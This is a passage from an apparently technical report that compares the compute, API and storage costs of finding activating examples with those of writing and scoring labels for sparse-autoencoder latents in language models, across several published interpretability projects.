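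The two kinds of label can also disagree. Among 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, the example-based and VocabProj labels were similar for 41% and had no clear connection for 13%. For most of the rest, one label was broader than the other or the two described different aspects of the latent. Output methods are also poorly suited to latents that aren't tied to particular words, such as one that responds to a token's position in the text.

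### How cheap are the output methods?

VocabProj takes very little compute. For a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it takes around $10^{15}$ operations, about as many as running the model on 66,000 tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations with top examples, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ with VocabProj and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ with TokenChange. The TokenChange figure corresponds to running the model on only about 8,000 tokens in total. But TokenChange amplifies one neuron at a time, so each neuron needs its own run on 1,024 tokens. For the model's roughly 240,000 neurons, that comes to 245 million tokens, nearly 80 times as many as the search it is supposed to replace. Starting each run at the neuron's own layer would save only about half of the computation.

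The estimate for top examples is also too high because it uses six operations per parameter for each token, which is the usual figure for training. Running a model takes about two. With this correction, VocabProj needs about 46 times fewer operations than the search, rather than 140 times.

One search covers all the latents, while TokenChange must be run separately for each one. A search of 10 million tokens takes about as much subject-model compute as running TokenChange on 9,800 latents. TokenChange is practical for a few interesting latents, but it would take a billion tokens for a dictionary of a million.

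### Asking the subject model

The subject model can also write the label itself. Paulo and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Kharlapenko and others in which the model is asked what a placeholder word means. As the model processes the prompt, the program inserts the latent's direction into the activation at the placeholder. The model then answers as if the placeholder meant what the latent represents, and that answer becomes the label. If this works for latent 2, the answer should mention bridges.

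At 50 tokens per latent for the prompt and answer together, a million latents would take 50 million tokens, half as many as in Anthropic's search, although generating text is slower than reading it. The method depends on the subject model being able to produce a description of the direction, and a small model such as GPT-2 may be unable to. The description also reflects how the inserted direction affects the model's output, which may differ from what makes the latent fire on ordinary text.

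Researchers could instead train a model to describe latents, using directions paired with finished labels. Those labels would normally come from activating examples, so they would still have to search for examples first. The training would be worthwhile if the model could then label many later dictionaries, but the model would probably also learn the mistakes in its training labels.

### Agents that test their own guesses

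In a research programme that began in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that investigates one latent at a time. The agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to guess what activates the latent, write sentences that should or shouldn't activate it, and run them through Gemma 2 2B. It can also write pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, or look for cases where its guess fails.

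For example, a latent that fires on passages about video might respond to any mention of video or only to recorded evidence. The agent ruled out the broader label by writing sentences about music videos, which didn't activate the latent. A fixed set of examples might not have included any music videos.

On 27 latents, the agent's labels averaged 81.6%, slightly below the 83.8% for Delphi's ordinary labels. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, so labelling a million latents would cost at least $390,000, or 300 times EleutherAI's estimate for labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents. The agent also still relied on the search, since it began with examples from 30 million tokens, three times EleutherAI's recommended minimum.

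The agent's main advantage may be in difficult cases. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 latents by hand and judged that 19 of the labels had serious faults. Seven of those 19 latents seemed to be more about the model's next word than the text before it. The agent could have amplified such latents to see their effect, but it seldom did, because this didn't improve its scores.

Human experts ran into the same problem. One researcher labelled a latent as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Detection only measures how well a label predicts where a latent fires, so an output-based label like the researcher's may score low and still be the better account of what the latent does.

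### Checking a label without a search

Sentences written to fit a label can show that the label is too broad, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it is too narrow. If a latent that fires on both footbridges and viaducts is labelled "footbridges", every test sentence would mention a footbridge, and the latent might fire on all of them. An agent could discover that the label is too narrow by testing other structures, but only if it thought of them.

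To test fairly what a label misses, researchers need texts on which the latent fires, chosen without using the label. Detection and fuzzing both use such texts, so they still depend on a search. With 100 randomly chosen activating texts, researchers can estimate to within about 10 percentage points the share of firings that a label covers.

Labelling latents without examples shortens the search by only 29% in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, because it removes 40 of the 140 examples each latent needs and the other 100 must still be found. Scoring a random sample of 1,000 latents instead of the whole dictionary would remove most of the encoder's work, but the subject model would still have to process just as much text to find examples for the latents that rarely activate.

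## Does finding the examples cost more than writing the labels?

Finding the examples usually costs less than writing the labels. For a single dictionary on a mid-sized model, an efficient search costs a few dollars or less, while writing the labels costs tens of dollars and scoring them costs hundreds. The search becomes the larger expense when researchers want examples of very rare latents, label only a few latents from a huge model, or use slow software.

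### What the published prices include

EleutherAI's figure of $1,300 for labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents covers only calls to Llama 3.1. The same job would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $200,000 with earlier methods. None of these figures includes the search for activating examples, but the search would add little for a model as small as GPT-2. At the speed used in the earlier estimates, an A100 would take about two minutes to run GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and encode the activations for all 1.5 million latents.

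The $8,500 estimate also seems to leave out most of the scoring. At July 2024 prices, a million labels from Claude cost $3,400, and a million scoring calls cost $2,540. One label and one scoring call for each of 1.5 million latents would cost $8,900, close to the estimate. But a scoring call covers only five texts, and EleutherAI's detection test uses 70 texts per latent. The full test would take 14 calls per latent and cost about $53,000 for all 1.5 million.

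For a million latents, Paulo and colleagues give a price of $200 for labels from Llama 3.1 70B and $5,880 for detection scoring with 100 texts per latent. Detection costs more because the scoring model reads about 17,000 tokens per latent, while the explainer's 40 examples contain only 1,280. The two prices also assume different rates per token, and at the scoring rate a million labels would cost at least $440.

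Longer prompts can make labels much more expensive. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured pattern language, uses this formula for one label:

$$P_{\text{in}}(T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{feature}}) + P_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

The two $P$s are the prices of input and output tokens, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length of the instructions and worked examples, $T_{\text{feature}}$ is the length of the latent's own examples, and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the answer. Labelling a GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 latents costs between $54 and $68 with GPT-4o mini, depending on the method, or $1,088 with GPT-4o. These totals imply that the explainer reads up to 17,000 tokens per label. Much of that text is the same for every latent, so reusing the processed prompt would lower the cost.

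Labelling with agents costs even more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests an agent that makes 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per latent and costs $0.006 per latent, 34 times as much as a single call. With frontier models, this would rise to as much as $0.13. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used an average of 13.3 million tokens per latent, and 19 of its 25 labels passed the tests. At that rate, labelling eight latents takes more tokens than Anthropic's entire search. When a budget limited the agent to about 3 million tokens per latent, only two labels passed.

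Scoring can also fail if researchers cut its cost too far. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the odd-one-out test, with five protein fragments at a time. On 20 latents with known meanings, Claude was right 17% of the time, about the same as guessing, when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when the limit was 512. Testing 141 latents cost $28.76, and they estimate that testing the full dictionary of 2,048 would cost about $420.

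The table converts these prices to a million latents.

| Source | Work | Model | Price per million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Labels | GPT-4o mini | $160 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Labels | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | Labels | GPT-4o mini | $2,200 to $2,700 |
| EleutherAI | Labels | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Labels from an agent | GPT-4o mini | $6,000 |
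| Paulo and colleagues | Embedding test | Small embedding model | $500 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Detection | Llama 70B | $5,880 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing | Llama 70B | $6,760 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Detection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $55,000 |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Odd-one-out test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $204,000 |

The 2024 and 2025 prices may be out of date, but the price of the cheapest kind of label has barely changed. Figures in the 2026 agent study work out to about $180 per million labels for single calls to GPT-4o mini, close to EleutherAI's figure from two years earlier.

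### What GPUs and storage cost

GPU rental prices rose during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures showing that the price of Nvidia's H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 in August. The cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 from October, and $8.50 for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 prices have risen 160% since January. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds a lower median price of $1.60 for a group that includes the A100, H100 and H200.

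The calculations below use $2 an hour for an A100 and $5 an hour for each of Goodfire's GPUs, whose type the company doesn't give. They use $20 per terabyte per month for storage, roughly the list price at large cloud companies.

### A comparison for Llama 3.1 8B

The two costs are

$$\text{search} = \frac{T}{R}\,p + \text{storage} \qquad\qquad \text{labelling} = Mc$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens searched, $R$ is the number of tokens that one GPU processes per hour, $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour, $M$ is the number of latents to label, and $c$ is the price of one label.

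For a single dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, an A100 would take about 15 minutes to run the model on 10 million tokens and encode the activations, which would cost $0.50. Writing the labels costs $26 at $200 per million labels, and testing them by detection costs another $770. If a simpler program took four hours, the search would still cost $8.

The explainer processes 1,280 tokens of examples per latent. For the whole dictionary, that is 168 million tokens, 17 times the length of the corpus the subject model processes. The explainer also has nearly nine times as many parameters as the subject model.

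For this dictionary, searching around 520 million tokens would cost as much as writing the labels. A corpus of that length would contain 40 examples of a latent that fires once every 13 million tokens.

### A comparison for a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2 Thinking is more expensive to run. The table uses Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs and leaves out encoding and storage. The last two columns give the number of latents at which the other work costs as much as the search, assuming Llama 70B at Paulo and colleagues' prices.

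| Tokens searched | GPU-hours | Search cost | Same cost as labels for | Same cost as labels and detection for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 16 | $80 | 400,000 latents | 13,000 latents |
| 3 billion | 480 | $2,400 | 12 million latents | 390,000 latents |
| 40 billion | 6,350 | $32,000 | 160 million latents | 5.2 million latents |

For example, a team that searches 100 million tokens and labels a million latents would pay $80 for the search and $200 for the labels. If it labels only 1,000 latents that matter for a particular investigation, the labels cost 20 cents and the search still costs $80. If the explainer is instead an agent running on a frontier model, at $0.13 per latent, the same 1,000 labels would cost $130, which is more than the search.

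The search cost is proportional to the GPU price. The 100-million-token search costs $32 at $2 an hour and $135 at $8.50 an hour.

Rare latents can push the cost much higher. Finding 40 examples of one latent that fires once in a billion tokens would cost $32,000. If the dictionary had a million latents that rare, the same search would serve all of them. Excluding the cost of encoding, each latent's examples would then cost about three cents, still 160 times the price of a label.

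### Why the search catches up as dictionaries grow

The label bill grows in proportion to the number of latents. The search bill grows faster, because a larger dictionary needs more text and also takes more work to encode each token. With $k$ tokens of text per latent, the search costs more than the labels when

$$k\,(2N + 2dM)\,q > c$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters that the subject model uses per token, $d$ is the number of values in an activation, and $q$ is the price of one operation.

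The cut-off that Templeton and colleagues found for rare concepts suggests a value for $k$, because finding 40 mentions of a concept at the cut-off takes about 40 tokens of text per live latent. Applying this to Kimi K2 Thinking at Goodfire's speed gives:

| Live latents | Tokens searched | Search, with encoding | Labels at $200 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 million | $39 | $200 |
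| 10 million | 400 million | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 million | 4 billion | $74,000 | $20,000 |

Finding the examples costs more than writing the labels once a dictionary has more than about 24 million live latents. If the team also scores every label by detection, it needs 100 more examples per latent, but scoring is so expensive that the search costs less than labelling and scoring combined until about 240 million. The largest dictionaries described earlier had 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 15 million for GPT-4, so they fall below both thresholds. Both thresholds would be lower if some latents were even rarer than the cut-off.

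### What projects have actually spent

These calculations assume efficient software. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) report measured times for a much longer search than usual, covering 2.3 billion tokens of the Pile on A100s. They price GPU time at $1 an hour and estimate that writing a thousand labels costs $2.13 to $5.09, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| What they searched for | Number | Hours | Search cost per thousand |
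|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in all of Gemma 2 2B | 239,616 | 185 | $0.77 |
| Neurons in all of Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 361 | $0.79 |
| Latents in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary | 16,384 | 524 | $31.98 |
| Latents in a larger Gemma 2 2B dictionary | 65,536 | 622 | $9.49 |

The search cost six to 15 times as much as the labels for the smaller dictionary. It cost about two to four and a half times as much for the larger one, because that dictionary had four times as many latents but the search took only 19% longer. The labels cost more than the search for the neurons.

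This is the best evidence that the search can be the larger expense in practice, but much of that expense came from the software. For the smaller dictionary, the search processed only about 1,200 tokens per second. At the speed assumed for Llama above, an A100 could run Gemma 2 2B on the whole corpus in about 17 hours, which would lower the search cost to around $1 per thousand latents. Puri and colleagues searched one dictionary at a time but planned to search several together. They also split the corpus into single sentences averaging 26 tokens, which may have slowed the model further.

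By contrast, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, spent less time finding examples than analysing them. They searched 24 million tokens for examples of latents in transcoders at every layer, which took five hours on one A100. They then used 100 examples per latent to trace which earlier tokens had caused it to fire, which took eight hours per 1,000 latents. At that rate, analysing one 16,000-latent transcoder would take about 130 hours, or about 26 times as long as the search for all the layers.

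Results from other projects suggest the same. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports searching 49 million tokens, then evaluating at most 1,000 latents to save computation. In the Apertus-8B experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, most of the time was spent waiting for language model calls, not on GPU work. But each of their corpora had only 320,000 tokens, so the search was very unlikely to take most of the time.

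No published account seems to cover all the costs of one dictionary, including search, storage, labels, scoring and staff time. The comparison must combine prices from different projects, so the thresholds could easily be several times too high or too low.

### More layers and longer storage

Adding layers doesn't necessarily make the search a larger share of the total cost. If one run of Llama 3.1 8B covers all 32 layers, searching 10 million tokens for examples of all 4.2 million latents would cost about $1.50, and labelling the latents would cost $840. With a separate run for each layer, the search would cost $16.

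For 100 million tokens, the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking take up 1.1 TB after compression, which costs $22 a month to store. The run that produced them costs $80, so storing them for about four months costs more than running the model again. Storing every layer would cost $1,320 a month for 60 layers, but the run would still cost about $80 if copying the extra activations didn't slow it down. Keeping the activations for more than two days would then cost more than running the model again.

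Storing the 60 GB list of non-zero values for a million latents, from the earlier example, costs only $1.20 a month.

Storing training data costs far more. At $20 per terabyte per month, the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month. This is a cost of training the dictionaries, although a search that reuses the data may require keeping some of it for longer.

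### Which costs come back?

| Cost | When researchers pay it again |
|---|---|
| Running the subject model | The model or the corpus changes, or they no longer have the activations they need |
| Encoding | The dictionary changes, or they need examples they didn't save |
| Storage | Every month |
| Labels | The dictionary changes, or they want to use a better explainer |
| Scoring | The labels change |

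Whether researchers repeat the search or the labelling more often depends on what they change. If they try five explainers on the same latents, they pay for labels five times and for the search once. If they train a second dictionary on the same layer, they can reuse saved activations instead of running the subject model again, but they still have to encode the activations and label the new latents. They also have to pay for the training. Jedryszek and Crook expect that training two extra dictionaries, even on saved activations, would cost more than the $28.76 they spent on scoring.

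A new version of the subject model usually means paying all the costs again, so the ratio of search cost to labelling cost stays the same. Search takes a larger share if the team adapts its old dictionary and keeps the old labels as first guesses, because it then needs new examples for every latent but new labels only for those that changed. Over six new versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, searching 3 billion tokens each time would cost about $14,000, while relabelling 100,000 of a million latents each time would cost $120.

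### The cost of building the search

Engineers' time may cost more than the GPUs. At $100 an hour, a week of an engineer's work costs $4,000, as much as 50 searches of 100 million tokens each on Kimi K2 Thinking, or 20 million labels at the lowest prices.

According to Anthropic's post, its engineers had to spend time redesigning both the search for activating examples and the shuffling of training data as the work grew. They had chosen their first shuffling method because they could build it quickly. Anthropic predicts that engineering will be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability research. The post is a recruitment notice for engineers, so Anthropic has a reason to emphasise this, but the redesigns it describes are specific and plausible.

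Engineering work can also pay for itself quickly. At $5 per GPU-hour, Goodfire's run over 3 billion tokens would cost about $2,400, while a simpler program running for a full week on the same machines would cost $67,000. The difference would cover about 16 weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

A team that labels one dictionary for a small model has little reason to build a system like this, since it can use Delphi and accept a slow search. At larger scale, Anthropic's engineers report that they no longer had to think about shuffling once the new method worked. Most of the engineering work is done once, but a new model architecture or inference server can require code changes even if the corpus and labelling method stay the same.
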